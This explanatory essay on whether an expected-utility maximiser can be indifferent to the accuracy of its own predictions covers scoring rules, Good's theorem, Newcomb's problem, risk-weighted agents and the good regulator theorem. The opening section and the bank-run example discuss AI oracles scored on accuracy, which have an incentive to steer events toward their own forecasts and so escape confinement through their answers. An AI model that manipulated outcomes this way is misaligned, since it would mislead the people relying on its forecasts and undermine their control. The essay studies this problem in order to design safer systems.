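# Can an expected-utility maximiser be indifferent to the accuracy of its own predictions?

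## What would it mean for a maximiser to be indifferent to its own accuracy?

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximiser is an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, that gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. It estimates how probable each of its possible acts would make each outcome, then picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The agent relies on these predictions to choose, but whether it must care about their accuracy depends on what "caring" means. It can place no value on accuracy in itself and still pay for a better forecast. An agent that very much wants to be right may also do nothing to make its predictions come true.

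Philosophers have long sorted states of mind by their "direction of fit". A belief should change to fit the world, as a map should be redrawn when it doesn't match the streets, whereas a desire calls for changing the world, as a builder changes a house to match the blueprint. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes it as widely accepted that rational belief aims at truth, and discusses epistemic utility theory, a programme that explains this aim with the tools of decision theory. On that account, a rational believer treats closeness to the truth as something to maximise. But an agent can bring its beliefs and the world closer together by changing either one, and nothing in the mathematics gives an agent that simply maximises closeness a reason to prefer changing its beliefs.

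The more recent source of the idea is the proposal for an oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* defines as a system that can act on the world only by answering questions. The paper examines whether that restriction would make a very capable system controllable. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement and point out that the answers still reach people who act on them. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. Designers would therefore like an oracle that tries to answer correctly but has no incentive to make its answers come true. Such an oracle may not need to be a maximiser. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor could replace the utility function in one such design, and Armstrong (2019),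 in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers that it could.

### Acts, states and probabilities

The best-known version of expected utility theory is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with a walk in doubtful weather. The walker has two acts, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. There are two states of the world, rain and no rain, and each pairing of an act with a state gives an outcome. With some utilities filled in for illustration, the table looks like this:

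| | no rain | rain |
|---|---|---|
| walk without umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| walk with umbrella | 7 | 7 |

The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all states *s*, of the probability of the state times the utility of performing the act in that state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If the walker puts the chance of rain at *r*, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 10(1 − *r*), and taking it has an expected utility of 7 whatever *r* is. She leaves it at home if *r* is below 0.3, for example at 0.2 (8 against 7), and takes it if *r* is above 0.3, for example at 0.4 (7 against 6).

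John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions concern the consistency of those preferences and do not limit what the agent may value. *Expected utility agent* (Yudkowsky and alexei) notes that the utilities can reflect selfishness, altruism or paperclips. An agent may therefore value accuracy, but the theory does not require it to.

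Savage's states have one feature that matters a good deal for forecasts. They are the parts of the world that the agent does not control, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes it a condition of an adequate decision table that the states be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong otherwise. A student reasons that if he is going to pass the exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying makes it more likely. The cure is to let the probability depend on the act:

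$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \text{ if } a)\,u(a,s)$$

Decision theorists disagree about how to read the "if" in "the probability of an outcome if the agent performs an act". Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so it also favours acts that are signs of good outcomes they don't cause. The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box beside it holds a thousand dollars. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, which has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000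 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In most forecasting examples the disagreement can be set aside, because an announcement affects its readers causally and both theories count causal effects.

### Measuring accuracy

Measuring the accuracy of a probability requires a scoring rule, a formula that takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a number. Let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper, is the squared distance (*p* − *y*)². The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better, though some authors flip the sign and call them rewards.

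The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise confident errors differently. If a forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance and it happens, her Brier penalty is 0.98. Had she said 0.1 per cent, it would have been 0.998, which is barely worse. On the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the same change raises the penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, and for a forecast of zero the penalty is infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so "more accurate" always means more accurate by some particular rule.

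What makes a rule respectable is that a forecaster cannot game it. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with first posing that problem, and John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability to be *q* can expect no better score than the one she gets by reporting *q*, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the check takes one line. Her expected penalty for reporting *p* is

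$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at *p* = *q*. If she believes 0.30, honesty has an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.50 would raise it to 0.25 and reporting zero to 0.30. An innocent-looking alternative, the plain distance between *p* and *y*, fails the test. Under that rule the same forecaster would do best to announce that the event is impossible.

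The first term on the right, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty for misreporting. The second, *q*(1 − *q*), is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest for a fair coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. An honest forecaster of coin tosses therefore scores badly, and she can't improve her score as long as *q* is fixed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define propriety under this condition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They ask which forecast scores best when the observation is drawn from a given distribution, and that distribution does not change with the forecast. If the report can change *q*, the forecaster can also lower the second term by making the outcome more certain.

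### Where a prediction enters

In the umbrella table, the walker's prediction only guides her choice. Her *r* appears in the formula only as a probability. Nobody hears it, and she gets no reward for being right about the rain. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.4 changes what she does, but raising it further to 0.8 does not.

A prediction may also be among the things that the utility function values. Write *v* for everything else the agent cares about, and add a term for the Brier penalty:

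$$u = v - \lambda\,(p-y)^2$$

The number λ sets how much of everything else the agent would give up for a better score. For the walker, λ is zero. Epistemic utility theory goes to the other extreme and drops *v*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a version in which the options are possible states of belief rather than acts, and the utility function measures only how well each would represent the world. The Brier score is one of the most popular measures of this.

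A prediction is also an event with consequences, whether a person says or prints it or a computer writes it to memory. Publishing a rain forecast may increase umbrella sales but won't affect the rain, whereas publishing a forecast of a petrol shortage may cause the shortage by prompting drivers to fill up. When a forecast can affect what it predicts, the announcement belongs in the table as one of the agent's acts, and its consequences belong in the probabilities *P*(*s* if *a*).

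### Four kinds of indifference

Setting λ to zero gives *indifference in aim*, meaning that the utility function assigns accuracy no value for its own sake. Most people are indifferent in this way to the accuracy of most of their predictions. A commuter who predicts that her train will leave at 8.10 wants to get to work, and being right about the time adds nothing to the benefit of catching the train. The standard example in writing about AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence.

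*Indifference to information* is a much stronger condition. An agent has it if it would give up no money, time or effort to make its predictions more accurate. The paperclip maximiser does not have it, because better predictions help it make more paperclips. If it must choose between two wire suppliers and cannot tell which will deliver, it will give up some wire to find out. Indifference to information does occur in ordinary life, but usually for one decision at a time. The walker sees a black sky, puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent and takes her umbrella. If someone offers to sell her a refined estimate that will fall between 85 and 95 per cent, she should pay nothing for it, because she would take the umbrella at any figure in that range.

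In *decoupled choice*, the agent's choices stay the same when its predictions change. A driver who fastens his seat belt on every trip, whether the road is an empty lane or an icy motorway, makes that choice regardless of his estimate of the risk. Decoupling can be rational. If one act has a higher utility than every other in every possible state, a maximiser will pick it whatever probabilities it holds, provided the act does not alter which state comes about. An agent whose choices never respond to its predictions gains nothing practical from improving them, so it will give up nothing to improve them unless it values accuracy for its own sake, as a retired meteorologist might if he carries an umbrella every day but still buys a better barometer. An agent can also ignore a piece of information without its choice being decoupled. The walker under the black sky ignores the refined figure, but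 on a brighter morning her choice would depend on the forecast.

Decoupled choice is hard to reconcile with Savage's theory. Savage defined an agent's beliefs by its preferences, so that to think rain more likely than heads is to prefer betting on rain when the prize is the same. If that is all there is to belief, an agent cannot predict one thing and consistently bet on another, because its bets determine what it predicts. The encyclopedia's article on decision theory raises a doubt about this definition, since one can imagine people who think an event more likely and still fail to bet accordingly. Decoupling requires that possibility, because it treats a prediction as something separate from the agent's bets, such as a figure the agent can report. In a degenerate case, an agent likes all outcomes equally and so has no stake in accuracy or anything else. Savage excluded this case with an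 axiom requiring the agent to prefer at least one act to another.

An agent has *indifference to steering* if it does nothing, through its predictions or its later actions, to make events match what it predicted. A teacher who privately expects a pupil to fail, but teaches him as carefully as before, is indifferent in this way. A host who has told everyone that the party will end by eleven, and starts switching off the lights at a quarter to, may not be.

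An agent whose utility function contains no term for accuracy can still have a reason to steer events towards its predictions. For example, an analyst who cares only about money, but whose bonus depends on her Brier score, gains when events match her forecasts, so she has a reason to influence those events if she can. The paperclip maximiser would be in the same position if customers paid it in wire for accurate forecasts. Conversely, a television weather forecaster may care about accuracy above all else and never steer anything, but we learn little from that because she can't affect the weather. The hard case is an agent that can influence the events it predicts and does better when it is right, but doesn't influence them.

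### A forecast of a bank run

A bank run supplies the lever in its simplest form. Banks lend out most of what they take in, so a bank that could meet its obligations in a normal week may fail if enough depositors ask for their money at once, and each depositor's decision depends partly on what she expects the others to do. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If nobody reads the forecast, the true probability of a run is 0.30. If depositors read it, the true probability becomes

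$$q(p) = 0.30 + 0.25\,p$$

Every ten percentage points in the published forecast add 2.5 points to the danger. A forecast of zero leaves the danger at 0.30, the same as publishing nothing, and a forecast of certainty raises it to 0.55. If a forecaster studies the bank's books, arrives at 0.30 and publishes that figure, she honestly reports what she believed beforehand, but the true probability rises to 0.375 once people read her forecast.

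The example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where the forecaster is a newspaper's AI. A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. It is a fixed point if it is correct once announced. The paper uses a cubic curve instead of the straight line, and on that curve three forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, would each be correct once published. The straight line makes the arithmetic easier and has a precedent in Armstrong and O'Rourke's work. In one of their simulations, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 when the published forecast was 6.

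All four kinds of indifference can apply to the bank's forecaster. She may or may not value a good score for its own sake, and she may or may not pay to look at the books again. If she keeps her savings in the same bank, she may or may not move them when her estimate rises. When choosing *p*, she may consider how it will affect the depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that she knows how readers will react to each forecast and that the designer of her scoring rule does not, which makes things harder for anyone who wants to hire her.

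## Must an expected-utility maximiser want accurate predictions?

An agent that doesn't value accuracy for its own sake can still lose by predicting badly. If the walker trusts a wrong forecast and leaves her umbrella at home, she gets wet, which she dislikes even if she doesn't mind having been wrong. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses, and expects to gain whenever some possible finding would change its choice.

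Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea further back. Savage proved a version in 1954, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched one in the 1920s on two manuscript pages, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either pick an act now or first make an observation, with possible findings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and then pick. Before it looks, the expected utility of an act *a* is an average of what the act would be worth after each finding:

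$$EU(a) = \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k), \qquad EU(a \mid e_k) = \sum_s P(s \mid e_k)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all findings. The most it can expect is

$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k)$$

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each finding, so it can expect

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k)$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Let *a*\* be the act that is best now. It is still available after the agent has looked, so whatever the finding, the best act at that point is at least as good as *a*\*. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the expected gain from looking:

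$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\Big[\max_a EU(a \mid e_k) - EU(a^* \mid e_k)\Big]$$

None of the brackets can be negative, so the gain can't be either. The gain is zero if *a*\* remains a best act after every finding that has some chance of occurring, and positive if at least one such finding would make another act better.

The walker's decision shows the size of the gain. With a 0.4 chance of rain, she carries the umbrella, for a utility of 7. If she sees a perfect forecast first, she will leave the umbrella at home when it is going to be dry, for a utility of 10, and take it when it is going to rain, for 7. Her expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1.8 units of utility for the forecast.

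The proof needs more assumptions than its length suggests:

- The agent has a single probability for each state, and its acts do not influence which state obtains.
- Looking costs nothing, and it leaves the states, the available acts and the value of each act in each state as they were.
- The possible findings exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns which of them is true and nothing else.
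- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, meaning that its new probability for each state will be its old probability for that state given the finding.
- The agent is certain that it will then pick the act with the highest expected utility.

Skyrms illustrates an observation that changes the state with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says he checked by lighting it. The last two assumptions can also fail. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. Neither should expect to benefit from an experiment.

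Real observations rarely make anything certain, but this does not matter much. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight that makes "it is green" more probable without settling it. The only condition Skyrms places on the agent's beliefs about the coming change in its opinions is that it trust the opinion it is about to have. Given that its later probability for something will be, say, 0.7, its present probability for that thing must also be 0.7. Ulysses did not trust the opinion he would have after hearing the Sirens. He expected their song to persuade him that the rocks were harmless when they would be as dangerous as ever, so he arranged not to be able to act on what he heard. A maximiser in his position turns down an influence on its beliefs because it wants them to be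 accurate when it acts.

### Errors that cost nothing

The walker would give up 1.8 in utility for a perfect forecast, but some large errors do not lower her expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and she puts it at 0.95, an error of 0.55. She carries the umbrella, as she would with the correct figure or any other prediction above 0.3. If she instead puts the chance at 0.25, an error of only 0.15, she leaves the umbrella behind and her expected utility is 6 instead of 7.

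Small improvements in accuracy can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate of 0.4 by *d*. If *d* is 0.05, she ends up at 0.35 or 0.45 and takes the umbrella either way, so she gains nothing from the forecast. The gain stays at zero until *d* reaches 0.1, then becomes 5*d* − 0.5, which is 0.5 for *d* = 0.2 and 1.5 for *d* = 0.4. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the geometric reason. When an agent has finitely many acts worth considering, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, so a small change in belief doesn't alter the choice of an agent well inside a region.

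A maximiser may also undervalue information because it computes the expected gain with its own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.05 when it is really 0.4. She calculates that a perfect forecast would raise her expected utility from 9.5 to 9.85, so she will give up at most 0.35 units of utility for it. Under the true chance of rain, the forecast would raise her expected utility from 6 to 8.8, a gain of 2.8. If she were certain that it would stay dry, she would give up nothing to check. Good's theorem gives a maximiser a reason to seek information wherever it has relevant doubts, but not where it has none, however wrong it may be.

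### Utility as a score of predictions

The umbrella problem can serve as a scoring rule, if a crude one. Take any prediction *p*, find the act that would be best if *p* were the true probability, and score *p* by the utility that this act brings once the weather has declared itself. A prediction above 0.3 scores 7 in all weathers, and a prediction below 0.3 scores 10 if dry and 0 if wet. To turn these into penalties, compare each with the best that the walker could have done in that weather:

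| prediction | penalty if dry | penalty if it rains |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
| above 0.3 | 3 | 0 |

This score is proper, because a walker who believes that the chance of rain is *r* can't expect a better score from any other figure. Another figure could at most change her act, and she already regards her own act as best. The same construction gives a proper score for any decision problem in which neither acts nor predictions affect the states, so every maximiser's utility function rewards accuracy in this limited sense, even when λ in the earlier formula is zero.

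The umbrella score is not strictly proper, though, because 0.35 and 0.95 always receive the same penalty. It would be strictly proper only if every difference between two predictions could change a choice. Ramsey's manuscript comes close to such a case. As Skyrms describes it, the agent chooses the value of a continuous variable, and the best value shifts with the probability. Under Ramsey's conditions, any evidence that bears on the probability has positive value. A farmer who can open a sluice by any amount, unlike the walker, may have a use for the difference between 0.35 and 0.36.

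An agent with only crude choices can get to the same place if it doesn't know which of them it will face. The walker may have to decide about an umbrella, a picnic, a cricket ticket or a line of washing, and each decision has its own threshold *t*, the probability of rain at which she would switch. Scale the penalties so that needless precaution costs *t* and a soaking costs 1 − *t*. (For the umbrella, dividing by ten gives 0.3 and 0.7.) Suppose she believes *r* but acts on *p*. She loses nothing by her own lights unless the threshold lies between the two figures, and when it does she expects to lose the distance from *r* to *t*. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, her expected loss is

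$$\left|\int_p^r (r-t)\,dt\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}(r-p)^2$$

This is half the expected increase in the Brier score from misreporting. The loss grows with the square of the error because doubling the error spoils twice as many decisions and doubles the average loss in each.

Schervish worked out the general relation in 1989. His paper, *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, treats both the proper scoring rules and the simple choices between two acts as special cases of one method. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight that the agent gives to decisions with threshold *t*, which combines how likely it is to face them with how much is at stake. The penalties for a prediction *p* are then

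$$\text{if it rains: } \int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \qquad \text{if dry: } \int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt$$

The resulting score is always proper, and it is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Equal weights give the Brier score. The weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score, whose penalty if it rains is −log *p*. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses the theorem to explain why a practical agent should care about accuracy and why it might prefer one measure of it to another.

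Few people have weights as tidy as these. It matters a good deal to Levinstein whether the chance that his house will burn down in the next year is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because he would pay much more for insurance if it were 1 in 100. He sees practically no difference between one in a million and one in ten million. His practical score is therefore sensitive to small probabilities down to a certain point and flat below it.

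The weights also determine which information is more valuable. In another of Levinstein's examples, a baseball fan gives her team an even chance of winning. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20 per cent chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. If she expects the kind of decisions that the Brier score summarises, she prefers to know the pitcher (an expected penalty of 0.1875 against 0.2). If she expects the kind that the logarithmic score summarises, she prefers the gamble (about 0.55 against 0.56). Some information is better whatever the weights. Given equally sound methods, a poll of 5,000 voters is better than a poll of 50 for any decision about the election.

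Levinstein's account requires that neither the agent's acts nor its credences change the probability of the event. The bank's forecaster changes that probability when she publishes, so she cannot use this argument to show that honesty will serve her best.

### Which maximisers are indifferent to information?

By Good's theorem, a maximiser expects to gain nothing from an observation exactly when its present choice would remain a best choice after every finding it thinks possible. This is common when the observation is weak, as with the refined estimate offered to the walker under a black sky. Agents are much less often indifferent to every possible observation, because one of these would reveal the true state. For an agent to be indifferent even to that one, its present choice must be at least as good as every other act in every state it considers possible, as fastening the seat belt may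 be for the driver who does so on every trip.

A maximiser may also be indifferent to accuracy because it likes all outcomes equally or is already certain of the state. In a more contrived case, its utilities do not vary within some event, so it has no practical use for details about what happens there. Outside these cases, it wants accuracy because accuracy can lead to outcomes it prefers. Wanting accuracy does not imply having it, so theorists who argue that a competent agent must contain a good model of its world need further premises about what the agent achieves.

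The threshold argument makes it even harder for an agent to remain indifferent to the accuracy of its predictions. An agent that may face many kinds of decision about the weather, with probability thresholds scattered from 0 to 1, can use almost any improvement in its forecasts. If a machine only ever chooses between the same two acts, an improvement is useful only if it could move a forecast across the single threshold for that choice.

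### Costs, spoilers and opponents

People often decline information, usually because it isn't free. A perfect forecast is worth 1.8 to the walker, so she would buy it at a price of 1.5 but refuse it at 2. She maximises expected utility in both cases, and she is neither indifferent to accuracy nor averse to learning.

Waiting can also lower an agent's expected utility, and Skyrms shows how Good's theorem can mislead an agent that ignores this. If an agent can always get another piece of free information and can postpone its decision for any finite time, applying the theorem at every step means it always looks again and never acts. Each look is worth taking as long as a choice follows it, but an agent that always looks never chooses, so an evaluation of that policy has to include whatever the agent loses by doing nothing.

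In other cases, knowing a fact makes an act less valuable. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. If she read a plot summary and learned who the villain is, she would prefer the biography, so she is right to refuse the summary even though it is free. She is averse to learning one particular fact, but she can still be a perfect maximiser, because learning it would lower the value of reading the novel. Schwarz points out that her enjoyment depends only on her not knowing who the villain is, whoever it is. When she reads the summary, she learns both the villain's name and that she now knows it. Good's formula leaves out the second fact, which is what spoils the novel.

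Opponents and trading partners can penalise knowledge in a similar way. Suppose a farmer's harvest is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An insurer who also puts the chance of rain at 0.4 offers cover that leaves her with 7 in any weather. She buys it, since 7 is better than an expected 6. If she is offered a perfect forecast in front of the insurer, he will not insure her once she has seen it, because she would want cover only when she knew that rain was coming. Without cover she gets 10 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. She should therefore refuse the forecast, and would give up as much as 1 to avoid it. If she could read it in secret, she would average 8.8, as the walker did, so she is averse to the insurer knowing that she has seen it. She still maximises expected utility, but seeing the forecast removes her option to buy insurance, and Good's assumptions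 do not allow information to remove an option.

### Looking into Newcomb's box

The answer depends heavily on whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenter offers to let the agent look into the closed box before it chooses, and warns that her predictions are just as reliable for people who receive this offer. An evidential agent reasons that once it has looked, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because doing so will then clearly gain it an extra thousand dollars. But agents who take both boxes usually find the closed one empty. With the same 99 per cent predictor as before, looking would cut the agent's expectation from $990,000 to $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

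Such an agent is strongly averse to learning, yet it maximises expected utility as evidential decision theorists define it. Schwarz explains why Good's formula doesn't show that the agent should look. An agent that expects to take one box without looking is almost sure that the box is full. If it puts that probability of 0.99 into the formula, looking appears to be worth $991,000. But on the evidential view, deciding to look is a sign that the box is empty, so the agent can't use its old probability to evaluate looking. A causal agent may keep its old probability, because looking doesn't change what is in the box. It takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it gains nothing by looking and is indifferent to this piece of information.

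Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, provided that the information is really free and affects the agent's expectations only by telling it about the state. Schwarz doubts this and offers two cases against it. In one, the agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which is irrelevant to the choice. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she foresaw that it would not. The agent initially thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will become confident that she foresaw this and take the white box, which is worth $1 by its initial probabilities. If it looks, it will take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by the same probabilities. An agent that follows causal decision theory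 therefore prefers not to look.

In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if it had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone now offers the agent a note identifying the box with the dollar, with 90 per cent reliability. The agent expects a dollar if it follows its inclination without reading the note. If it reads the note, it will follow the note instead and expect 90 cents.

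These seem to me to be real but narrow exceptions for causal agents. Good's algebra is still correct, but it doesn't fit these situations. Looking at the weather gives the agent evidence about the boxes that no weather report contains, because it shows that the agent is the kind that looks. The note interferes with an inclination that was already a better guide than the note. A causal agent can therefore be averse to learning and still maximise expected utility, but only when something in its surroundings has responded in advance to how it decides.

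### Agents that depart from expected utility

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent need not have a single probability for every event. If it knows nothing about a horse race, it might entertain every probability from 0 to 1 that the favourite will win. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even relevant information. One reason is dilation, in which evidence turns a single probability into a range.

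A bet on a coin toss can give an agent with vague probabilities a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent knows that the coin is fair and has nothing to do with a race, but its probability that the favourite won the race could be anything from 0 to 1. It judges a bet by the lowest expected utility its probabilities allow. It would accept a bet that gains 3 if the coin lands heads and loses 2 if tails, because the expected utility is 0.5. A friend who has seen both results offers to say whether they match, where a match is heads and a win for the favourite, or tails and a loss. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the favourite won. If they don't, it becomes the probability that the favourite lost. After either answer, the probability of heads could be as low as 0, which would make a loss of 2 certain, so the agent would decline the bet. It should therefore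 give up as much as 0.5 in utility to keep the friend from answering.

This agent is averse to learning, but it is not an expected-utility maximiser because it has no single set of probabilities with which to compute an expectation. A maximiser would have to assign a single probability to the favourite winning. At 0.9, it would accept the bet if the friend reported a match and decline it otherwise, which would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 1.25. At exactly 0.5, the friend's answer would leave the coin at even odds and so have no value. Whatever probability it assigned, the maximiser would never give up utility to avoid hearing the answer. The imprecise agent's aversion also depends on its cautious decision rule, and milder rules merely permit it to refuse the answer.

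The other well-known departure keeps precise probabilities but changes how the agent uses them. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *f* of the probability of getting at least that much. With *f*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *f*(*x*) = *x*², unlikely improvements count for less, so the agent favours safer acts. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) uses a lottery of a hundred tickets to show how this leads an agent to avoid evidence.

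The agent holds one ticket, without knowing its number, and must choose between a sure $1,000 and a gamble. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. If utility is proportional to money, the squared weights give the gamble a value of 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10, so the agent prefers the sure $1,000. Before choosing, it can find out for free whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the gamble has a 10/11 chance of paying $2,000, and the agent will switch to it because it now values the gamble at about $1,653. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the gamble, so the agent would pay up to $9.90 not to know. An ordinary maximiser with the same utilities values the gamble at $1,090 and would take it with or without the information, so the information is worth nothing to it.

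The result doesn't depend on Buchak's formula. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit Peter Wakker with proving in 1988 that it arises in every theory that permits violations of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two acts share should not affect the choice between them. An agent can avoid the result by making a plan beforehand and sticking to it even when it later prefers to do something else. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes the result to the risk of misleading evidence. Almost any relevant finding carries some risk of leading the agent to abandon an act that would have turned out better. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance that the evidence will lead to a better choice always outweighs that risk, but it may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

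Buchak suggested that such an agent might still have a purely epistemic duty to examine evidence, even when doing so is bad for its practical aims. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that the same caution can apply to accuracy itself. If an agent cares only about how close its credence in some proposition is to the truth, but weights the possible scores in Buchak's way, it can do better by its own standard by leaving evidence unexamined. So valuing accuracy does not guarantee that an agent will want to learn. But an agent that maximises expected accuracy under a proper score never expects to lose accuracy by examining free evidence, as long as examining it does not change what the agent is trying to predict.

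## How accurate must a competent agent's predictions be?

Good's theorem is about what a maximiser wants, but an outside observer can see only what an agent does and how often it succeeds, not what it wants or predicts. Several theorists have tried to show that any agent that succeeds reliably must contain a fairly accurate model of its surroundings, whatever it cares about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without any internal representation. If Brooks is right, an agent could be highly competent without needing any predictions, accurate or not.

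### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study how a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, manages a system, such as the aircraft around it. An event in the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event in the system, and they call this mapping from events to responses a model.

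To prove this, suppose the regulator responds to the same event sometimes with *r*₁ and sometimes with *r*₂, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome slightly more often would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the outcome would be the same, and it loses nothing by always giving one response.

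The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by johnswentworth, suggests that the title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper. A mapping from events to responses is only a rule of behaviour, and the rule may be to do the same thing every time. A driver who fastens his seat belt on every trip would count as a model of the road without knowing whether it was icy. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either. By this measure, a thermostat that reliably holds a greenhouse at five below zero regulates it as well as one that holds it at twenty above. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani 2024) similarly argues that both this theorem and a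 related principle from control theory define an internal model so permissively that the definition covers systems that don't use one.

One repair is to make the regulator's task harder. In johnswentworth's version, information about the system has to pass through a bottleneck before the regulator can use it, and under suitable conditions what passes through must amount to a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without an apparent model, and they prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having one. Because this interpretation is always available, the observer can't use it to determine whether a particular agent makes predictions of its own, let alone accurate ones.

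### Success under changed conditions

Success at a single task reveals little about what an agent knows, because a fixed habit may be enough to achieve it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) therefore require the agent to succeed in many altered versions of the same task. They describe the environment as a causal network made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. An intervention alters the task by changing one or more variables, perhaps at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible in the altered environment.

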